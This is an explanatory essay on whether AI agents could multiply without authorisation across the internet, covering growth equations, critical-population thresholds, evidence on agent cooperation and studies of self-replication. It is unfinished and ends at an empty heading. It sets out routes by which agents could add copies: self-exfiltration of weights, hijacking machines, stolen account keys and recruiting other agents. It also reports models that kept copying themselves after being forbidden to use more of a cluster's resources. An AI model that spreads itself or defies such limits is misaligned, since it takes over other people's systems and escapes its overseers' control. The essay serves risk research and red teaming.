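# Could AI agents multiply across the internet? The growth arithmetic, the assumptions and the early evidence

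## What the forecast says and what the Cambrian comparison means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. It can run code, open web pages, send messages or work through an online account. Developers have built many agents since 2023. Some researchers and AI company leaders now warn that agents could soon multiply across the internet without anyone deciding to launch the new ones. In some versions of the forecast, the copies also develop into different kinds, as animals did in the Cambrian period more than 500 million years ago.

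Crawley and Tanaka (2026), researchers at Harvard and NTT Research, describe a cycle in *Ecology of AI Agents* in which agents break into computers and secretly start more agents there. The larger group is then better at breaking into computers, so it grows further. They fear a "population explosion of misaligned agents", meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a similar warning about agents and botnets. Crawley and Tanaka call their mathematical model of the idea a toy theory and do not offer it as a precise prediction about real populations.

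### Three claims that travel together

Axios' *The bot population bomb*, a news report of February 2026, shows how easily several forecasts merge into one. Within a few paragraphs it describes developers launching large numbers of agents, compares this to the Cambrian, and expects agents to "begin copying and improving themselves". There are three separate claims in there:

- People will deploy many more agents than they do now.
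- Agents will spread without permission, by setting up other agents on machines or accounts that nobody gave them.
- Spreading agents will diversify, because copies will differ, later copies will inherit the differences, and the better survivors will become common.

The claim about deployment is the easiest to believe. Counts of running agents over time, or at least of paid usage, would help to check it. Axios quotes the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan, who starts from the eight billion people alive and reckons that "you get to a trillion agents very quickly" once people use them seriously. That would be 125 agents per person. The figure seems a little more plausible given how freely companies already start agents. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 at once on a single mathematical problem. But cost could limit growth. Axios calls swarms of agents "expensive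 and exhausting" to run, and expects the costs to exceed the benefits unless early users can show everyone else that the tools are worth having. Even a trillion agents would be no more alarming than a very large industry if people started them, paid for them and could switch them off. Whether agents can spread by themselves is a separate question.

Evidence for unauthorised spread has to show that an agent can get hold of computing power nobody gave it and start a second agent there, and that the second agent can do the same. Even then, the number of agents grows only if new ones appear faster than old ones stop. Crawley and Tanaka list ordinary reasons for stopping: an agent uses up its budget, loses its access, or someone detects it and shuts it down.

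In the forecast, a *unit* is one active AI system that can help add further systems, and the *population* is the set of units active at a given time. A stolen copy of a model stored on a disk is not a unit, and neither is a hacked machine with no agent running on it. If one agent directs several helpers and they all act as one system, the whole group counts as one unit. A news report that "an AI copied itself" could therefore describe an event that added no units. New units also don't have to be copies, since an agent may recruit another agent that somebody else is already running. This is one way the claims connect, because the more agents people deploy, the more there are to recruit.

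Showing that agents would diversify takes further evidence: that copies differ from one another, that they pass those differences on to their own copies, and that some differences help an agent last longer or copy itself more often. A population can grow very large without any of this. Crawley and Tanaka allow agents to differ in their model, but they hold the proportion of each type fixed as the population grows, so no type can gain on another. We therefore can't infer anything about new kinds of agent from their growth results, even if those results are right.

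### What an agent is made of

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), explains this loop well, though it is otherwise fiction. At each step, the program sends the model a prompt containing the request, the context and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the process. The programmer Simon Willison similarly describes coding agents as writing code, running it, inspecting the results and trying again. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, adds more parts. *Agents of Chaos* describes it as connecting a model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels, so it can continue a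 job when nobody is typing.

The loop can take very little code. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* put the first version of BabyAGI, an agent program from the spring of 2023, at under 150 lines, and its larger contemporary Auto-GPT at 7,300. Anyone can copy either program in moments. Auto-GPT could also start other agents, but only to delegate work within one system, which would add nothing to the population as Crawley and Tanaka count it.

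The model is the part of an agent that takes the most computing resources. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Running the model to get output is called *inference*, and it uses computing power at every step of the agent's loop. An agent can send prompts over the internet to a company that runs the model, usually through a paid account with a secret key. It can also run a model on hardware it has access to, but then it needs the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models.

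Because of this division, copying an agent doesn't always copy the model it uses. Axios reports that people typically run OpenClaw on their own computers, and that it calls on bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek to carry out tasks. Copying OpenClaw to a second computer therefore copies the loop but not the model, which still runs in a data centre on an account that the provider can close. A copy with its own weights doesn't need a provider, but it does need a machine powerful enough to run them. Besides recruiting existing agents, Crawley and Tanaka consider three routes to new ones. Agents run on stolen account keys would still depend on a provider. Those that use open-weight models on other people's hardware would not, nor would an agent that transferred its own weights out of the company that holds them. They note that Anthropic has studied this last possibility, *self-exfiltration*,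 in fictional test scenarios.

Two older terms from computer security come up constantly in this subject. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices under common control. A worm can assemble a botnet, but criminals also build botnets by other means, and a worm can spread with nobody in command of it. An infected machine is not always a working member of a botnet. Crawley and Tanaka point to botnet models that separate compromised machines from those connected to the network's organisation, and they use this distinction in their definition of a unit.

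Spreading agents could resemble a worm, a botnet or both. A conventional worm can be a small program with fixed instructions, and it runs on nearly any machine it infects. People worry about agents because they can adapt their actions to what they find, but an agent needs a supply of inference wherever it goes.

### What happened in the Cambrian

The Cambrian explosion was a burst of new animal forms that began about 540 million years ago. Most of the major animal groups, including worms, molluscs, arthropods and chordates (the group that includes humans), appear in the fossil record within roughly 20 to 25 million years, according to *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals*. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* favours a more drawn-out account than the popular picture in which they arrive almost at once, with the modern groups emerging through the Cambrian and some perhaps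 later still.

The Cambrian "explosion" was fast only on a geological timescale, so nobody who applies the term to software can mean its pace literally. The comparison is even looser about what increased. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* describes the fossil record as showing a rise in the number, diversity and disparity of animal forms, where disparity is how much the forms differ from one another. The number of individual animals may well have risen too, but the term does not refer to that. A trillion agents of the same kind would therefore be closer to an algal bloom than to the Cambrian explosion.

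Variety of form does not guarantee variety in ways of living. *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals* presents evidence that fits an early burst of body plans and a much later filling of ecological roles. Tuna and squid, for example, have very different bodies but live in much the same way. The same caution applies to AI agents, since a catalogue of several hundred agent programs might cover only a handful of different activities.

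The paper on homeobox genes reports no single trigger for the Cambrian explosion. Reviewers of the evidence favour a cascade of environmental and ecological changes, such as rising seas that created shallow-water habitats. The paper adds that these changes could produce complex bodies only in animals that already had suitable genes. Inheritance preserved new traits in those animals, whereas human developers mostly do this for today's agents by writing new versions and dropping old ones.

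### How the comparison entered AI writing

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, made two remarks in the spring of 2023 that are easy to confuse. On 2 April, in a post reprinted by the newsletter Everyday AI, he called "AutoGPTs" (agent programs in the style of Auto-GPT) the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for a model. He likened one call to the model to one instruction on a computer, so that a developer can string many calls together into a program. He did not compare anything to the Cambrian in that post.

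Karpathy's post of 6 May was about language models. He wrote that the open-source ones were showing "early signs of a cambrian explosion". Mushen and Shannon reproduced the post in *AI's Cambrian Explosion*, for the same newsletter. In *What to do in a Cambrian explosion?*, Abdullin also took him at the time to be writing about language models, and gives a timeline of what had impressed people. Meta announced a model named LLaMA on 24 February 2023, for researchers only, and its weights leaked within a week. Within days people had compressed such models to run on laptops and phones, and soon they were adapting them on a single consumer graphics card. One variant, Vicuna, cost $300 to train.

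This use of the phrase is closer to biology than most later ones, because the variants had a common ancestor and inherited its weights, with changes. But people did all the copying and chose which variants to keep.

A month later, a story by von Wendt and colleagues, published on the forum LessWrong on 6 June 2023, applied Karpathy's phrase to a wave of specialised agents rather than models. The plot moves through deployment, spread and diversification. Developers release thousands of agents, and one experimental agent, built to improve itself, begins placing copies of itself on outside servers. The copies differ slightly, "like the mutations of a virus", and once people write detectors, only the copies that escape detection keep multiplying.

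The story explains very well what selection among agents would mean, but it is not evidence that any of it will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented under the story that current open-source models were not smart enough to start such an ecosystem, and that he expected the best systems to stay in the big labs. Von Wendt replied that he and his co-authors had not chosen the scenario as the most likely one. Kokotajlo's doubt about ability concerned the models of 2023, so it needs to be checked again with each new generation.

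The phrase "cyber Cambrian" has no settled definition. It makes most sense as a name for only the claim that agents will diversify, since a boom in deployment or the spread of identical agents would have little in common with the Cambrian.

### The "population explosion" and the figures on web traffic

By February 2026, Axios was reporting a "population explosion" of agents and saying that they were going through their own Cambrian explosion. Its examples were Gas Town, the programmer Steve Yegge's system for organising dozens of coding agents that monitor one another; OpenClaw; and Moltbook, a discussion forum for bots. People designed these systems and put them online, so they are decent evidence that deployment is growing and that developers are inventive.

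Axios also wrote that the bot share of web traffic "grew rapidly in 2025", without giving a figure. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), published two months later, put automated traffic at just over 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. A rise of two percentage points is hard to call rapid. Imperva sells protection against bots and so has a reason to make them sound important, which makes its modest figure more credible. Other firms see other parts of the web and might measure a steeper rise.

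The bigger problem is that the 53% counts every automated visitor, including search-engine crawlers and simple scripts of a kind that long predates language models. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* notes that the same study treats AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots, but the 53% does not separate them out. Imperva writes that AI-driven bots "have surged dramatically", but its summary of the findings gives no figure for the increase.

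Web traffic is also a poor measure of how many agents there are. One busy agent can load thousands of pages, and the automated share of traffic rises whenever people browse less. An agent that copied itself to a hacked server might barely show up in web traffic. Data that tracked AI agents separately over several years would help test the deployment claim. To check for unauthorised spread, investigators would have to examine the machines and accounts on which agents run.

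## The arithmetic of growth and the effect of cooperation

Crawley and Tanaka describe the balance between new units and lost ones with two short equations, one for agents that work alone and one for agents that work together. Their main result, which follows from the second equation, is that a group of agents can be too small to sustain itself while a larger group of identical agents grows without limit.

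The equations use six quantities:

- N is the number of units active at a given time.
- τ (tau) is the average length of a round, meaning one attempt to add units. It could be an hour or a month.
- q is the chance that a unit working alone succeeds in a round.
- p(N) is the chance that N units succeed when they all work on one shared attempt.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a success adds. For a shared attempt it is the number added per existing unit, so the total is κN.
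- μ (mu) is the loss rate, the share of existing units that stop working during a round.

Both κ and μ depend heavily on factors outside the agents, such as how much hardware they can reach and how quickly defenders react. Crawley and Tanaka pick illustrative values for them and don't claim to have measured either.

### Agents that work alone

Suppose each unit makes its own attempt in every round. On average Nq attempts succeed and each success adds κ units, so the population gains κqN units and loses μN. The change is the difference between the two:

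τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here dN/dt is the rate at which N changes over time. The population grows if κq is larger than μ, or equivalently, if q is larger than μ/κ.

As an example, not from the paper, take κ = 2, q = 0.15 and μ = 0.2. In one round, 100 units make 15 successful attempts, gain 30 units and lose 20. N therefore grows by 10% a round and doubles in about 7 rounds. If q were 0.05 instead, the 100 units would gain 10 and lose 20, and N would halve in about 7 rounds. With these values of κ and μ, N grows only if q is above 0.1.

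Additions and losses both scale with N here, so ten units and ten thousand units grow or shrink by the same percentage. If agents worked alone, a lab could learn from a small test whether a large population would grow, as long as the test conditions resembled the real ones.

The equation only describes averages, and small groups can die out through bad luck. If successes and losses occur independently and one at a time, then with q back at 0.15, a single founding unit has about a 76% chance of eventually leaving no active descendants, and a group of ten has about a 6% chance. This is a standard calculation for branching populations and, again, is not from the paper. So agents that would multiply on average might still need several escapes before one led to a lasting population.

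### How cooperation creates a threshold

Now let all N units work on one shared attempt in each round. They might divide the work, specialise or build on each other's discoveries. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κN units, so the equation becomes:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The chance of success, p(N), still has to exceed μ/κ, but it now depends on the size of the group, N. If larger groups succeed more often, there may be a size at which p(N) first reaches μ/κ. The group shrinks below this *critical population* and grows above it. Crawley and Tanaka call this self-sustaining growth *takeoff*.

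Ecologists call this pattern the *strong Allee effect*. An Allee effect exists when members of a small population do better on average as the population grows. In 1932, for example, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Under a weak Allee effect, small populations still grow, but slowly, while under a strong one, populations below a threshold shrink. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, which uses polar bears as its case study, notes that Allee effects may help people eradicate pests and invasive species.

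The same would apply to agents. Under a strong Allee effect, a single escaped agent would probably die out by itself. Defenders facing a large population would not have to find every agent, because once they pushed the number below the threshold, losses would tend to eliminate the rest. But somebody could cross the threshold just by launching many agents at once.

To get a number for the threshold, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for p(N). They treat an attempt to add units as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, where each step opens several options and only some lead anywhere. Their formula rests on three assumptions:

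- Searching one level deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail.
- Each extra level multiplies the amount of work by the same factor.
- N units do N times as much useful work as one unit.

From the first two it follows that doubling the work always cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. With the third, the same goes for doubling the number of units. If a group of N_ref units succeeds with probability p_ref, then:

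p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

The exponent β (beta) is the *collaboration gain*. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β), so a larger β means extra agents help more. In the theory, β comes from the shape of the search tree, but in practice researchers would estimate it by testing groups of different sizes.

The critical population is the N at which p(N) equals μ/κ. Putting μ/κ on the left of the formula and rearranging gives (N/N_ref)^β = (1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ), and therefore:

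N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

This only works if κ is larger than μ. Otherwise, losses would match or exceed additions even if every attempt succeeded, so no group of any size could grow.

In the paper's main example, a lab has tested groups of up to 16 agents and found that groups of 16 succeed 10% of the time. The population needs a 20% success rate to grow (μ/κ = 0.20), and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The success rate rises from 10% with 16 agents to about 12% with 32 and 18% with 256, and reaches 20% at about 463. The lab would find that the population couldn't sustain itself at any size it had tested, although a population of 500 of the same agents could grow.

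The word "takeoff" makes the growth in this example sound more sudden than it is. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a thousand units would succeed about 22% of the time and the population would grow by only about 2% a round. At 10,000 units it would grow by about 8% a round. These growth figures follow from Crawley and Tanaka's formulas but are not in their paper. They correctly note that p(N) approaches 1 as N increases, but with these values the success rate doesn't reach 50% until the population exceeds 300 million units. Whether 2% a round is alarming depends on τ. If a round takes an hour, the population would double within about a day. If it takes a month, defenders would have a couple of years before the population doubled.

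### How fragile the number is

β appears in the formula as the exponent 1/β, so when β is small, a small error in it changes the answer hugely. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 463 as an estimate. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling β while keeping the paper's other values. Only the 463 comes from Crawley and Tanaka, and the other entries are new calculations using their formula.

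| β | Success with 32 units | Success with 256 units | Critical population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0175 | 11.1% | 14.3% | about 13,400 |
| 0.035 | 12.2% | 18.3% | about 463 |
| 0.07 | 14.3% | 25.9% | about 86 |

The three rows are nearly alike for small groups. Someone testing 32 agents would have to distinguish between success rates of 11%, 12% and 14%, but the corresponding thresholds differ by a factor of more than 150.

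The threshold is also sensitive to the required success rate, though less so. If μ/κ is 0.25 instead of 0.20, perhaps because defenders remove agents a little faster, the critical population rises from 463 to about 2,900. At 0.15, it falls to about 82. A real estimate would need good values for β, κ and μ, and nobody has published any of them for agents that spread without permission.

### What happens when the assumptions change

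A threshold could exist even if it is hard to locate. But its existence also depends on some assumptions, and I think the most important is the one about what a success brings in.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that a joint success adds κN units, so a group ten times as large gains ten times as many. They have in mind a success that lets every unit in, after which each can set up new units in parallel. Finding a weakness that very many computers share might work like this. Getting into one company's servers probably would not, because their capacity is the same however many agents took part.

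Suppose instead that each success adds a fixed number of units, K, a variant the paper does not include. Additions cannot exceed K per round, while losses keep growing with N, so the population levels off below K/μ. With K = 1,000 and μ = 0.2, that ceiling is 5,000. With the paper's p(N), the population would stop growing at around 1,100 because most attempts fail. The Allee effect also disappears. In the paper's example, p(N) rises far more slowly than N, so additions per existing unit fall as the group grows, and small groups have the highest growth rates. This variant therefore reverses the paper's main conclusion without changing the benefits of cooperation.

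The equation also averages over a large risk, because all N units share one attempt, which succeeds or fails for all of them. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2 again, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. If p is 0.25, the population grows by 5% a round on average. But four rounds at a 25% chance typically bring one success and three failures, which leaves the population at 1.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92 of its starting size. A few very lucky runs raise the average, while most runs shrink.

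*Pushed beyond the brink*, an analysis of extinction in fluctuating environments, addresses this by defining Allee effects through the geometric mean of fitness, which reflects repeated multiplication. By that test, a typical run in the example grows only if p is above about 0.275, although average growth begins at 0.20. Using 0.275 instead of 0.20 in the formula raises the threshold from 463 to about 7,700. The gap between the two values of p shrinks when the jumps are smaller. With κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, μ/κ is still 0.20, but a typical run grows once p passes about 0.208.

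A population below the paper's threshold can also cross it by luck. A group of 300 would have about a 19% chance of jumping to 540 in the next round and, if it did, roughly an 80% chance of dropping back below 463 in the round after. For a population that gambles like this, the odds change at the threshold, but the outcome isn't guaranteed on either side.

Crawley and Tanaka test their third assumption, that N units do N times the useful work. If useful work grows more slowly, as N^0.72, the critical population in their example rises from 463 to 1,714. If a bottleneck makes useful work level off, with N = 1,500 as the scale at which this happens, the critical population is about 550, but no population can grow if β is below about 0.026. In their last variant, units interfere with each other so much that total useful work falls once there are more than 1,500 of them. The population then grows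 only between about 761 and 2,610 units, and it cannot grow at any size if β is below about 0.033, which is only slightly less than the paper's value of 0.035.

Scarcity would also limit growth. Crawley and Tanaka hold κ constant, which assumes that computing power, account credentials and agents to recruit never run short. They say κ should depend on N if these can run short. For example, if κ starts at 2 in the earlier case of agents working alone and falls linearly to zero as the population approaches some maximum M, growth stops at a third of M, where κ has fallen to 1.33 and additions only match losses. A population that overshoots its resources could collapse instead of levelling off. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* describes animal populations that become too large, crash below their Allee threshold and go extinct.

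The assumption about losses is perhaps the easiest to doubt. The model keeps μ constant as the population grows, but a large population might be much easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka mention this and leave it as an extension. Ecologists distinguish two kinds of Allee effect, as *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* explains. In a *component* Allee effect, one part of fitness, such as survival or reproduction, improves as the population grows, while in a *demographic* Allee effect, the overall growth rate improves. A component effect does not guarantee a demographic one, because something else may get worse as the population grows. Evidence that larger groups of agents are better at hacking would establish only a component effect.

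### Does cooperation actually help agents?

β is therefore the quantity researchers could most easily measure. Some data on it exist, but none come from agents adding other agents.

The public cybersecurity results that Crawley and Tanaka use cover no more than 16 agents. They come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the launch of a family of models. One of its tests, SEC-Bench Pro, checks whether agents can produce a working demonstration of a known software flaw. One agent succeeded on 71.2% of the tasks and a group of four on 74.3%. The score rose from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, and from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

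These are small gains. If four agents had attempted each SEC-Bench Pro task separately and their failures had been unrelated, all four would have failed on less than 1% of tasks. The group failed on 25.7%, compared with 28.8% for the single agent. Presumably some tasks were too hard for this model however many copies worked on them. An attempt to spread might have the same problem, since copies of one agent would tend to get stuck in the same places.

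Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to the results for 1, 4 and 16 agents, separately for each of five settings of how long the model reasons. For SEC-Bench Pro, the values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, so the 0.035 in their example is at least plausible. With the example's other values unchanged, that range would put the critical population between about 90 and 1,800. For BrowseComp, the values were higher, from 0.113 to 0.328. Each fit has only three data points, and OpenAI gave no trial counts or standard errors. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and warn against extending them to larger groups.

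On SEC-Bench Pro, the total amount of text a group produced, a rough proxy for work, grew as about N^0.54, where N is the number of agents. Sixteen agents therefore wrote about 4.5 times as much as one.

The largest groups in the evidence are in Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, a study from Microsoft Research.

 

The agents had six hours, without internet access, to rebuild existing programs from scratch. They had no manager. Each agent claimed a piece of work, told the others what it had found and merged its results into a shared codebase. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed was 19.31% with one agent, 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On one program, the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues tested up to 1,024 agents. The pass rate rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024.

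This is the best evidence that cooperation can keep helping in large groups. Treating the pass rate as a success probability gives a β for pandoc of about 0.06 up to 128 agents and about 0.04 from 128 to 1,024. This conversion is rough, and neither paper makes it. The gain seems to weaken with size, though one program is very little evidence. The scores also give partial credit to a program that passes, say, 55% of its tests, whereas a new agent that is only partly set up adds nothing to a population.

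Other experiments found that a team can be too big. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 agents working alone, in one team, and in ten teams of ten, keeping the best result each time. On all four tasks where they tried large teams, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. The researchers ran each large team size only one to five times, and the agents' shared forum listed only the newest and unread posts, so better communication tools might help. But they also saw agents copying each other's solutions, which helps small teams but makes large ones settle on similar solutions too early.

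One of the study's twelve tasks was to exploit a browser flaw, scored from 0 to 16. Single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40. The study did not test larger teams on that task. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents by 16.7%.

If small teams work best, the theory needs some rethinking. If 10,000 agents work in a thousand teams of ten and each team keeps what it gains, a team's success rate doesn't depend on how many other teams exist. The equation for lone agents then applies to teams instead, and there is no critical population beyond the size of a team. But if one team's discovery can help all the others, more teams raise everyone's chances and a threshold could return. Whether there is a threshold therefore depends a lot on how well discoveries transfer between teams, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

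Agents that think alike add less to a team than the same number of independent agents would. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) estimate the size of this effect. If r is the correlation between agents' answers, N agents are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. When r stays constant as the team grows, that number cannot exceed 1/r. Thirty small models that debated hard multiple-choice questions were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. Mixing models from different developers was the only change they tested that got past this limit. Agents can't divide up the work of answering a question as they can a search, so the result probably applies more to judgement than to search. It still suggests that a population of identical copies would cooperate less well than a mixed one, and that Crawley and Tanaka's β would depend on the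 mix.

The type of task matters at least as much as the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Teams did as much as 80.8% better on a financial task that agents could divide among themselves, and as much as 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scored above about 45%. However, the study gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. An agent that joins a spreading population brings computing power with it, so the negative results are too pessimistic for such a population.

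Steps that depend on one another still limit the speed-up, even with unlimited agents. Under *Amdahl's law*, if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n workers can speed it up by at most 1/((1 − f) + f/n). The speed-up can't exceed 10 when f = 0.9, or 2 when f = 0.5. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents on coding and data tasks and found that tasks with more parallel work generally gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts. An attempt to add units probably has both kinds of step. Many agents can look for opportunities at once, but the steps of setting up and checking a new system have to happen in order.

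In two other studies, adding agents eventually brought little or no improvement. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) connected more than a thousand agents and reported that performance followed a logistic curve, which rises and then flattens. If p(N) flattened below μ/κ, no number of agents would be enough. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), quality was essentially the same with 64 agents (0.964) as with 256 (0.967), and at 256 about 45% of the agents chose to sit out. Scores that high leave almost no room to improve, so this result is weak evidence about hard tasks. It does show that agents that add nothing may at least not hinder the others, in which case the bottleneck variant would fit better than the one where congestion reduces work.

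It seems fairly safe to conclude that cooperation helps on some hard tasks that agents can divide up, and that each extra agent adds less than the one before. Nobody knows whether the same is true of adding units. Crawley and Tanaka say that the software results don't directly measure p(N) and that the cyber benchmarks don't test whether a population can establish more active units. Existing replication tests mostly concern what a single agent can do, and they don't show how success varies with population size.

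### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka draw two proposals from the theory. The first, *ecological red teaming*, extends red teaming (attacking or stress-testing a system to find out how it could go wrong) to test whether a population of agents could grow. Researchers would measure how the success rate at hacking or self-exfiltration changes with the number of agents, how many new units the captured resources could support (κ), and how quickly unauthorised agents get shut down (μ). The second, *population pacing*, means increasing the number of deployed agents gradually, testing at each size, and staying below the estimated critical population. Labs would repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, because the critical population is smaller for more capable agents.

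They present pacing by population as an addition to Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the growth of capabilities. Their strongest argument for it is a gap in the evidence. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, while its mathematical run used about 10,000.

Ecological red teaming seems to differ from most multi-agent safety work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for example, looks at failures of cooperation, collusion and sabotage among agents, and Crawley and Tanaka class it with studies of fixed-size populations. Others support the general approach too. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three risk indicators from ecological models.

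Measuring this effect would be expensive. In the paper's example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises success from 10% to about 12%. To detect such a small difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, a lab would need around 3,300 attempts at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, but the larger group alone would require launching about 69,000 agents in total. Even then, the lab would learn only that β is above zero. Estimating β precisely enough to distinguish a threshold of 463 from one of 2,000 would take many more attempts. Tests with partial scores, which record how far each attempt got, would be cheaper, but it would again be unclear whether partial progress predicts complete success.

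Labs can measure p(N) on a sealed network that imitates real targets, but they can't measure κ and μ there, because those depend on real hardware, real defenders and how both respond. It would make sense to report a range of thresholds for different values of κ and μ, and to treat a wide range as a reason for smaller steps.

A company running 10,000 agents that all stick to their assigned work has no units in Crawley and Tanaka's sense, so a limit on its total number of agents is a precaution in case any of them join. Agents did recruit others in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so ecological red teaming would have to measure how readily agents join such an effort as well as how well they do after joining.

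## Whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself

The growth equations assume that an agent can add a unit. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly with one agent at a time. By mid-2026, two groups had shown agents breaking into test machines and setting up working copies, which then did the same to other machines. Both groups had deliberately made the machines easy to break into, so it matters a lot what the agents had to do for themselves.

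### Four ways to add a unit

The four routes to a new unit that Crawley and Tanaka consider differ in which models can use them.

- An agent can copy its own weights to another machine and run them there. For an open-weight model, this is just a very large file transfer. An agent that uses a closed model would first have to get the weights out of the developer's data centre.
- An agent can hijack a machine and run an open-weight model on it. Any agent can do the installing. If an agent based on a closed model does it, the new unit runs on a different and usually weaker model.
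- An agent can start a second copy of its program and connect it to a hosted model through a stolen or paid account. This works for closed models, and for open-weight ones that some company hosts.
- An agent can recruit another agent that somebody is already running, whatever model it uses.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can combine the first two by copying its own weights onto a hijacked machine. Nearly all the experimental evidence is about this combination.

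### Early tests of separate skills

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation" (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). An agent with this ability could make money, use it to get computing power, install its own weights and program on new systems, and change its approach when something failed. The definition did not require the agent to steal its weights, since someone else might leak them.

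Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three based on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to installing a small open-source model on a rented server. The researchers supplied accounts for most tasks and overrode the models' refusals, but the agents still completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks they considered easier than replicating in the real world, so the failures were good evidence that the agents couldn't replicate, though success would have been much weaker evidence that they could.

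RepliBench, which the British government's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, has the same limitation. Its 20 families of tasks cover four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the group Palisade Research, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. But a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 52%.

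The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a trend for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, with ten attempts by each model. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. The institute judged them "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

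To replicate, an agent must complete every stage in the same attempt, so the 60% is not its chance of replicating. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, and a single weak stage could bring that close to zero.

### Copying when the agent already has access

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the copying alone in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Their agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, had direct access to the destination, so it didn't have to break in. It copied itself in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues' summary.

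Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, instead examined whether agents would copy themselves too often without being told to copy themselves. They tested 21 models, with ten trials per model in each setting. In one setting, an agent had to keep an online service fast as the number of users rose. The agent ran on a cluster, a group of machines under common management software, and could add copies of itself with a single standard command.

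Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task in every trial, adding an average of two copies and never more than it needed. Qwen2.5-72B also completed the task every time, but it averaged 6.6 copies and exceeded the number needed in all ten trials. Zhang and colleagues then forbade the agents to use more of the cluster's resources. Under that rule, o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in every trial.

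Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That is a strong description of an agent starting too many servers on a system its operator had given it to manage. The cluster's software did all the copying, and the copies served one operator's system, so it isn't clear that they would count as separate units. The disregard of the ban is more worrying than the extra copies, because it suggests that an instruction not to expand won't reliably stop some models, even when expanding is only a means to an ordinary goal.

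### Breaking in and then copying

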